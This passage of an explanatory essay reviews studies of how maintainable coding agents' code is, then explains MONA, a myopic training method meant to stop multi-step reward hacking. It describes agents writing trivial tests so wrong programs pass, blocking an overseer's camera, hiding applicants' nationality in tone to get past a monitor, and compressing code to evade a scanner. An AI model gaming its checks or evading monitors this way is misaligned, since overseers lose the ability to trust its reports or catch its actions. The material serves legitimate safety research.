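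A merge decision is also an early judgement, because a maintainer who rejects a patch for its quality is predicting that it will cause trouble later. METR did not check whether those predictions were right. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted, so their predictions may not be very precise.

### Agents that extend their own programs

Researchers can see directly whether code makes later work harder only if someone builds on it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build on their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. An agent writes a program from scratch at a problem's first checkpoint and must extend it to meet new requirements at each later one. The agent never sees the tests, and each checkpoint starts a new session, so the code is all it keeps from its earlier work.

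In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The next checkpoint adds two more programming languages, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of that code.

The strictest score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all the tests from that checkpoint and earlier ones. GPT 5.5 scored highest of the 15 models, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Its score was 28.1% when only the current checkpoint's tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of explicitly requested features counted. No model completed any of the 36 problems. OpenAI has released newer models since, so 14.8% may no longer be the best result.

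Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions (named blocks of code) that are already very complex. To calculate it, the researchers give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

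CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, which rises as branches are added. Erosion is the share of all functions' mass that is in functions with a CC above 10.

A hypothetical program has one large function (CC 20, 100 lines) and two small ones (CC 5, 25 lines each). Their masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250 = 80%. If an agent adds a new feature to the large function, raising it to CC 24 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 288/338 = 85%. If the agent instead puts the feature in a third small function of the same size as the other two, erosion falls to 200/275 = 73%.

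The agents usually crammed new features into existing code. On one problem, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

For comparison, the researchers took up to 30 past versions of each of 473 Python projects that people had written.

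| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Human code also tends to get worse, particularly in verbosity, but it starts out much better. Erosion grew about five times faster per step in the agents' programs than in human projects. That figure is hard to interpret because an agent's step adds one feature to a small, new program, while a human project's step is the interval between two randomly chosen versions, often of mature software.

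Better instructions helped the agents write cleaner code from the start. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid problems such as oversized functions and needless checks, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as without the instructions.

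Erosion is a poor surrogate for how well an agent will do at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues report in an appendix that it had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). Program length predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Erosion may still matter to people who have to read the code, but the benchmark did not involve human readers.

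The agents got worse as the problems went on. Between the first and last checkpoints, the share that passed the tests of explicitly requested features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times. The agents' own earlier code may have caused some of that decline, but the later checkpoints may also have been harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give an agent the same later task on someone else's code.

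### The same task on human code and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made that comparison with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks. Before each task, they deleted the contents of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They then gave the same model the benchmark's original task twice, once with the developers' version of those functions and once with the agent's. They compared only agent versions that passed all the pass-to-pass tests and had not already solved the original task.

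The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the model worked on agent code instead of human code. It includes only tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
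| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 cases. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from professional software and often require changes to several files. Some of the other figures come from very few tasks. FeatBench had only 16 that all four models shared, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on that benchmark is a difference of two tasks.

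The full results are firmer evidence. Across all models and benchmarks, the two versions of the code led to different results in 454 of roughly 2,500 comparisons. The model succeeded only on the human code in 292 of these and only on the agent code in 162, so it completed 130 fewer tasks on the agent code, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Patel and colleagues ran each case only once, so chance must have decided many of the 454, but chance alone should have split them about equally between the two versions.

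The researchers then looked for code features that predicted which version would succeed. Four standard measures of the complexity and length of the code the model started from, including cyclomatic complexity, showed no significant relation to the result. A better predictor was whether the agent's version had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the developers' function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes a default. Such a change raised the odds that only the human code would lead to success by a factor of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

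This explains only part of the loss. A language model reviewed 262 cases in which the human code had led to success and the agent's different version had not. It traced the failing test to the agent's earlier change in 54 cases (about 21%). The researchers have not identified the cause in most of the others.

A test could detect a changed error message or default value, because both affect what the program does. In the shop example, such a change is more like the fixed date than the six copies. The agents' versions had passed the existing tests because those tests didn't cover the changed behaviour.

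### Agents that inherit their own failures

In real use, some patches that fail tests the agent hasn't seen stay in the code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept such patches. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier patches and once on code with its own. Five coding systems, each running on two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 comparisons.

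One sequence concerns a program that reads a "diff", a text listing the changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to let the program read a diff from a piece of text. The developers made the program treat the text like an open file. The agent instead split the text into lines, which removed the characters that mark where each line ends, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied its faulty splitting method and failed again.

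Across all comparisons, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier work (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss was 14.0 points under a stricter measure that also requires all tests from earlier tasks to pass. On the first task of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so random variation between runs does not explain the loss.

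Pan and colleagues separately analysed the 68% of comparisons in which the agent's earlier work already failed at least one earlier test. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when agents started from their own work instead of the developers'.

| The agent's earlier work | Comparisons | New task alone | New task and all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
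| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and has not already solved the new task | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

About 92% of the overall loss on new tasks came from cases in which the inherited code already failed a test. Agents almost never repaired these failures, partly because the tests were hidden, so they had no direct sign that anything was wrong. Only 1.9% of these cases ended with every test passing. Where the agent's code passed the earlier tests, there was no clear loss.

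Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. On the stricter measure, the 95% interval around +2.7 runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so the data are compatible with a loss of at most half a point. But on the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, which is compatible with agents' success rate being nearly 4 points lower when they build on their own code.

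The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' patches typically changed 17 lines in one file. Poor structure may do little harm in a program that an agent can read in full, and three tasks may be too few for it to build up. The loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, but two measurements can't show whether it would keep growing or level off.

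Another sequence shows that a patch can pass the earlier tests and still lead to failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python that had removed some names. The developers redefined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the task needed it. Its patch passed the tests for that task and the next one. At the third task, other code in the file relied on the names, and 8 of 10 tests failed. That code came from the project's real history and depended on the developers' solution, which put the agent at a disadvantage. But developers often write new code that depends on how someone solved an earlier problem.

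### Worse code, or too few tests?

Both comparisons can be read as tests of Prentice's criterion. Here, the criterion requires that, among code that passes the earlier tests, success on the next task doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Pan and colleagues detected no effect of authorship in their experiment, but in the experiment by Patel and colleagues, agent code lowered success by about 5 points.

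Patel and colleagues had already removed code that failed the existing tests, so inherited test failures can't explain this disagreement. But untested differences had more chance to affect later work in their experiment, because its agents rewrote whole functions that the next task was likely to involve. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, 55 of the 200 later tasks were independent of the earlier ones, and the agents' patches were usually small additions to code that people had written. The sequences in which agents passed the earlier tests were also easier than the rest. When agents started from the developers' code, they met the stricter measure in 54% of those sequences, compared with 24% of the sequences in which agents had failed the earlier tests.

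The two experiments also used different models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are older than GPT-5.6-Luna, and newer models may write code that is easier to extend or may handle awkward code better. This is a guess, because neither experiment tested the other's models.

Memorization may also have inflated the 5-point loss. SWE-bench tasks come from well-known public projects, so a model's training data may have included both the original code and its fix. A memorized fix would fit the developers' version of a function better than an agent's rewrite. Pan and colleagues mention the same risk for their own benchmark, but reason that memorization would also have given the developers' code an advantage where the agent's code passed its tests, and they found no advantage in those cases.

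The experiments suggest that a passing score fails to predict later trouble mainly because the tests check too little. Most of the loss that Pan and colleagues measured came from faults that existing but hidden tests could detect. The clearest cause that Patel and colleagues found was a change in behaviour that no existing test covered. In all three studies of later work, including the one by Orlanski and colleagues, standard measures of messy code poorly predicted whether the next task would succeed.

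Pan and colleagues recommend that teams using coding agents keep the tests from every earlier task and run them after each new patch. Their experiment did not include agents that could see those tests, so it doesn't show how much of the loss this would prevent. Rerunning old tests also can't help with behaviour that nobody has written a test for, such as the default values in the other experiment.

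An agent did all the later work in these experiments, so the results don't show that code quality is unimportant. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend the agents' code but decided they could not feasibly recruit enough developers. An agent may easily handle a 240-line function that a person would find exhausting. The maintainers in METR's study may have been right to reject patches for poor quality if people were going to look after the code.

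### More code, but few more releases

The amount of code developers produce with AI is an even weaker guide to the final result than test scores are. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared developers who had started using AI coding tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

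Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). A developer who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases would now make 280 and 13, which is more than twice as many commits per release.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. If maintainers would reject many of agents' patches, as METR found, reviewing them could easily become a bottleneck. But Demirer and colleagues measure software quality only indirectly, using data such as ratings and downloads, so their study does not show that agent code is harder to maintain.

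The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and it isn't yet possible to tell which from the data.

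## Can an agent be trained one step at a time and still act for the long term?

In the office example, an assistant that learned only from each day's score let faults pile up, while one that learned from ten days of scores also learned to adjust the satisfaction form. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to give an agent foresight without rewarding it for actions like adjusting the form. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent on one step at a time. Each step's reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, who can be a person or another AI system, makes this judgement before seeing the action's results.

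### Three objectives

Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the agent's action, r the reward and T the last step. Ordinary RL favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)]

where E stands for the expected value, given how the agent will behave afterwards. Myopic training drops everything in the brackets and leaves only the immediate reward:

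r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

MONA fills the gap with a different estimate of the future:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary RL and MONA both take account of the future, but an ordinary RL agent learns from the rewards that actually arrive later, whatever their cause, while a MONA agent learns from what the overseer expects to happen.

In the office example, a quick fix on the first of ten days scores 10 but lowers each of the nine remaining scores by 1. An overseer who foresees this gives the quick fix an approval of −9, for a total of 1. The durable fix scores 8 and gets an approval of 0, so the agent learns to prefer it. Adjusting the form lowers today's score by 1, and an overseer who sees no use in it gives it an approval of 0, so the agent leaves the form alone. If the overseer judges every day this well, the agent follows the 83-point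 plan, and all 83 points are real. Of the other two agents, the one with a ten-day horizon had a real total of 74, and the one with a one-day horizon had 55.

The overseer's estimate doesn't have to be exact. The quick fix actually loses 9 points later, but on the first day the agent will still learn the durable fix if the overseer expects the quick one to lose more than 2. If the overseer expects no later loss, the agent stays as short-sighted as before.

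Approval fails when an overseer notices that adjusting the form will raise later scores by 18 points and mistakes this for a real improvement. That overseer will teach the agent to adjust the form. Daniel Filan raised this problem of a middle level of knowledge in a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score has no reason to approve the adjustment, and neither does one who foresees it and understands the trick. Lindner agreed, but thought the middle case less likely than the other two.

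Approval is a form of reward shaping. Unlike the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, it doesn't cancel out over a whole run, because MONA never adds up a run's rewards. Approval can therefore change which behaviour is best, and any mistakes in it carry over into the agent's behaviour.

### Why preparing a later high score earns nothing

Ordinary RL gives the early action in a multi-step reward hack credit for the later high score, even if nobody understands how the two are connected. MONA gives the action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of it.

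Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives, a concept from earlier work on cause and effect in AI training. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if its action can influence that quantity and, through it, a reward used to choose that action. Under the theorem, a MONA agent at step i has control incentives on the state its action immediately produces, its immediate reward and its approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has them on every state and reward from step i to step T.

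The proof traces the causal chain from an action, through the states that follow, to a later reward. In ordinary RL, that reward counts towards the choice of action, so the agent can gain by controlling any state along the chain. With MONA, the action still affects the later reward, but that reward no longer counts towards the choice of action.

The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. It also describes only what training rewards, and agents don't always do what was rewarded. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good, and then be in a position to complete the hack. It might also have acquired goals that its rewards don't reflect, and pursue them over many steps. The developers say in a blog post about the method that it comes with no guarantees.

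They also looked for a general law that a longer horizon brings a higher total reward, but found a counterexample. Lindner gave Filan a version with two paths of three steps each. The first path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. Proving a general result would require assumptions about which environments are typical, and Lindner said the team found none it was happy with.

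### Approval-directed agents and process supervision

The idea predates the MONA paper. In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which would be guided by an overseer's approval of their actions instead of by outcomes. In the discussion under the blog post, one of Farquhar's co-authors traces the idea to Christiano and says the paper's contribution was to define it more rigorously and test it.

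Process supervision is a related approach in which a model receives feedback on each step of its work and not only on the final answer. According to Lindner, some people originally used that name for exactly what MONA does. It has since come to mean rewarding individual steps while still training the model on the sum of all the rewards. An agent trained this way learns to take steps that look good and also set up high rewards later, so the incentive for multi-step hacking remains.

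In the two tests with language models, Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same reward at each step and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The tests therefore compare MONA with process supervision in its current sense, and any difference in behaviour comes from the horizon.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The main experiment models a developer who relies on an agent to help check the agent's own work. The agent receives a short programming problem in plain English. In the first step it writes ten tests for the problem, and in the second it writes a program to solve it. A separate language model is instructed to rate whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem well. The reward for the program is mainly the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes.

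The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model already trained heavily in programming. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They trained it on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method with ten random seeds.

The ordinary RL agent earned more recorded reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality held-out tests. Both agents improved at first. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was writing trivial tests, often the same one ten times, and then wrong programs that passed them. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent solved the problem by calling Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary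 RL agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same answer.

An example with invented scores shows why ordinary RL and MONA favour different tests. Suppose thorough tests are rated 0.95 and the agent's program then passes 70% of them, while trivial tests are rated 0.90 and the program passes them all. In the experiment, the test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward, so the total reward over both steps is 0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 for trivial ones. Ordinary RL uses this total and therefore favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's rating, so it favours thorough tests, which score 0.95 against 0.90.

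The example depends on the small gap between 0.95 and 0.90. Filan asked why a MONA agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the model had no initial tendency to write them, and that the rater probably scored fuller tests higher even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this fairly imitates a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removes the pressure towards weak tests, but whether the agent then writes good ones depends on the rater and on what the agent tended to write before training.

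There are two other reasons for caution. First, the agent was told to program badly to create room for improvement, which is unusual, and the researchers believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. Second, the rater had no such instruction, so it was in effect a stronger programmer than the agent, while MONA is meant for agents that are more capable than their overseers. One of the paper's authors argued in the discussion under the post that a weaker model could probably have done the rating, because checking a single test is easy, but the experiment didn't try this.

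The same pattern appeared in a second two-step test, in which an agent made decisions about loan applicants. Ordinary RL led the agent to use applicants' nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it, while training with MONA did not lead to this.

### The camera and the boxes

A two-step task is too short to show what happens as the horizon grows, so Farquhar and colleagues also used Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in which an agent can block a camera. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid. It earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so the agent can push in both only if it blocks the camera first. For example, an honest agent that pushes in one box in 8 steps earns 0.92 points, while a dishonest one that blocks the camera and pushes in both in 20 steps earns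 1.80.

To create the approval, the researchers first computed the best behaviour for an agent whose goal is to put only one box in the hole. They then scored each action by how much reward this one-box agent could expect to earn afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't raise the score, because the one-box agent would never go on to push in a second box.

The researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full fifty. The fully myopic agent did what the designers wanted, but as the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera. They learned to do this at shorter horizons when they started from positions where fewer steps separated blocking the camera from the extra reward. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, agents learned to block it only at longer horizons.

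The researchers then added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. When the approval was very noisy, the most short-sighted agents could not do the task reliably. A somewhat longer horizon made up for this, because the agent then took more of the real rewards into account. There was still a range of horizons in which it did the task without tampering. Lindner told Filan that this range was roughly five to fifteen steps and that he had expected noise to do more damage. He also considers random noise a fairly harmless kind of mistake. An overseer consistently biased towards actions that happen to prepare a hack would be more of a problem.

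A safe range exists, which is encouraging, but the researchers could find it only because they already knew what the hack was. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would take has to guess, and the paper recommends guessing conservatively.

These results come from exact calculation, which is possible only in very small worlds. The researchers also trained neural networks in the same gridworld, using noise-free approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team released:

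| Behaviour | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath read these figures from the released data without retraining the agents, so they are not an independent replication. They also come from MONA's best case, in which the overseer already knew how to do the task perfectly. A developer with such an overseer could train the agent to copy the overseer instead of using MONA.

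In a further test, MONA removed a hack that the agent already knew. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. MONA's effect therefore can't come only from short-sighted agents failing to discover hacks.

### What MONA gives up

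MONA does not prevent hacks that an agent can complete in one step. In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. MONA also doesn't stop flattery within a single reply. Lindner describes the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, one reply at a time, as already more or less MONA.

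Farquhar and colleagues defend the tradeoff by arguing that single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually less dangerous. An agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten, and less opportunity to reach a situation no person has seen before. Designers can also choose steps small enough to limit the damage. These arguments are reasonable, but flattery shows that a single-step hack can be common and hard for the rater to notice.

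They also argue that monitoring is a poor substitute for MONA. Suppose a company trains an agent to earn money, and the agent discovers that it can send malicious emails and demand ransoms. A scanner that checks outgoing code might catch this. But if the company penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm and continues with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to the overseer, even if the overseer had never thought of the trick.

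But MONA also rules out good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't see its value in advance would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it.

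Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the drawback. Commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously once they saw it. He added that people can often understand a program's surprising openings by looking about ten moves ahead, in games that last around 200. An overseer who examines proposed moves carefully may therefore approve of many that nobody would have thought of. Lindner said that in research, too, he often recognises good proposals that he wouldn't have come up with himself.

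Two mathematical results in the paper support this view. If the approval of each action equals the reward that the best possible behaviour would go on to earn, the MONA agent also behaves in the best possible way. If the approval equals the reward that some expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step it can choose the action that would be best if the expert then took over, so it can do better than it would by imitating the expert. Both results assume that training finds the best action every time, and they measure success by the recorded reward, which may be the wrong measure.

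These experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose on ordinary tasks. Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks in which the highest recorded reward came from behaviour they didn't want, so MONA's lower reward came with better results. On tasks where the recorded reward is accurate, a lower reward means worse results. Filan suggested measuring that loss by training a Go program with approval from an overseer about as good as a strong amateur and seeing how far the program surpasses the overseer.

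Collecting approval also costs money, and Lindner expects that it would usually cost more than training on single steps saves in computation. Developers could get approval from human ratings, from a model trained to predict those ratings, or from a team that researches the likely effects of a proposed action. The main restriction is that approval must not depend on what the action actually led to, because otherwise multi-step hacking can return. MONA therefore conflicts with methods that collect feedback after the outcome.

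For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They judged that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to find them all. The general advice depends on how well people can detect hacking, so it could change as agents become more capable.

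### How large should a step be?

MONA's protection depends on what counts as one step. If the researchers had treated writing the tests and the program as a single step, the trivial tests would have been part of a single-step hack, and MONA would have rewarded them just as ordinary RL did. But if steps are very small, an overseer can hardly tell whether one of them, such as a mouse click, will help to complete a week's work.

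The paper advises designers to choose the largest step they can evaluate accurately, as long as it is well short of what the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. Lindner gave Filan a similar rule, adding that an agent should not be able to use a single step to set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A more capable agent can do more in the same number of actions, so a step that was safe for one model may be too large for the next. Better tools for overseers can allow larger steps, because they let people judge longer stretches of work.

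In the discussion under the post, one of the paper's authors suggested that a step for an agent that uses a computer might contain about 100 actions, such as clicks. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step, which seems safe and prevents simple mistakes. He expects occasional errors in approval to make the agent inefficient but not useless. For example, if the overseer of an agent booking a restaurant table wrongly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step. For longer research tasks, Lindner imagines letting an agent work for an hour instead of a day and then judging whether its approach is promising.

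For a coding agent, a natural step might be one patch. The immediate reward would come from the tests, and the approval would come from a maintainer's judgement of how easy the code will be to change later. That approval would probably be noisy, given how inconsistent the maintainers in METR's study were. The Camera Dropbox results suggest that an agent can learn from noisy approval if the errors are random. But if maintainers consistently preferred tidy-looking code that is hard to extend, the agent would learn to write that kind of code.

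### Evidence on larger agents

The language-model tests described here had two steps, and the fifty-step test was a gridworld, so no experiment had a language-model agent work through a long task. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but when the project began, language-model agents often failed to try sensible strategies, which made them hard to train over several steps by any method. He expected such training to be much easier by 2025.

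The researchers also tested two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents trained with ordinary RL tried several ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

The core team has since moved on to other work, according to the discussion under the post. Heath's follow-up uses only Camera Dropbox and a harder version of it. Lindner would like the next test to come from a team trying to build the best possible agent for a real task. That team would have to find a kind of approval that works in practice, and it could measure how much MONA reduces performance.

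## What can undo short-horizon training?

Myopic training doesn't reward an agent for a step that only helps it score higher later, but the agent may still come to pursue that later score. The approval it learns from may depend on what happens later. A slower process, such as choosing which version of the agent to keep, may favour versions that give up reward now for more later. Or the agent may plan ahead even though its training never rewarded it for doing so.

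### Approval that depends on the outcome

MONA requires the overseer to judge each action without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues used their loan task to test what happens when a developer breaks this rule. In this task, an agent rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision from the rewritten text alone. They designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that secretly encoded nationality in the rewritten text could therefore score much higher than an honest one.

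In this version of the test, a frozen model (one that was no longer learning) read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. Although the agent still learned from one step at a time, it learned to signal nationality by how favourably it described an applicant, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Myopic training had removed the agent's reason to coordinate with its own next step, but the agent could gain in the same way by coordinating with the frozen model.

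The signal can be subtle. In one example, a Welsh applicant's income barely exceeded her expenses, and an agent trained with ordinary RL wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentioned nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

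| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer rejects good plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer misjudges the action |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster foresees a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
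| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and looks at the result | The agent nudges the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same hacks as in ordinary RL |

The loan test with the frozen model is an example of the fourth method. With the third, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and just bid up the price. That would lead to the problem Filan raised, where an overseer foresees a high score but not the trick behind it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases. They tested only some of the six methods, so the order is mostly a reasoned guess.

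### An overseer that learns what to approve

A developer would probably train a model to supply the approval, because people can't judge every step. Heath, an independent researcher whose paper has not been peer reviewed, tried this in the Camera Dropbox gridworld. He trained two simple classifiers on a sample of moves, one to estimate the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it would lead to the hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would get an approval score of 0.5.

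In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original team's exact approval.

The two figures come from very different amounts of training. The original agents trained for about a million steps, roughly 650 times as many as the 1,536 in Heath's best run. An attempt at the task can take up to 50 steps, so his agent had time for only about 31 full-length attempts. An agent that has barely learned to push one box into a hole is unlikely to have discovered that it can push in two if it blocks the camera first. With more training, it might have learned the task, the hack or neither.

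A useful comparison would be an ordinary RL agent with the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking would not be evidence about the learned approval. Heath suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. He also ran most settings only once, and the 11.9% is the best result among them.

Even if a version of this experiment succeeded, the second classifier would still need examples of the hack, so somebody would already have to know what the hack looks like. This is a problem because MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent hacks nobody has thought of.

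### Selection between versions

A developer can train every agent myopically and still select for long-term effects when choosing among the agents. Krueger and colleagues showed this with the game in which one choice loses half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. They call that choice "cooperate", because the agent is helping its future self, and the alternative "defect". The reward depends on the agent's previous choice as well as its present one:

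| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent half a point more at the present step, whatever it did before. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore always defect and receive −0.5 at every step, while a learner that always cooperates receives 0.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners in parallel and regularly ranks them by their latest reward. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each one learns. Suppose eight of ten learners have settled on defecting, while two still cooperate by chance. The defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop replaces two defectors with copies of the cooperators, making four cooperators. Each learner's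 own training pushes it towards defecting, but if the outer loop acts often enough, cooperation can spread faster than training removes it.

Learners with an outer loop often cooperated, unlike those without one. Cooperation was especially common in large populations with short intervals, because a large population is more likely to contain a few unusual cooperators and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them. The same thing happened in a prediction task, where learners gave a wrong answer to one question because it made another easier to predict at the next step.

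Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop ranked learners after every step, so it can't have depended only on measuring reward over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before and is already collecting the benefit, so the outer loop picks cooperators when it picks the learners with the highest current reward. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up reward over the whole interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

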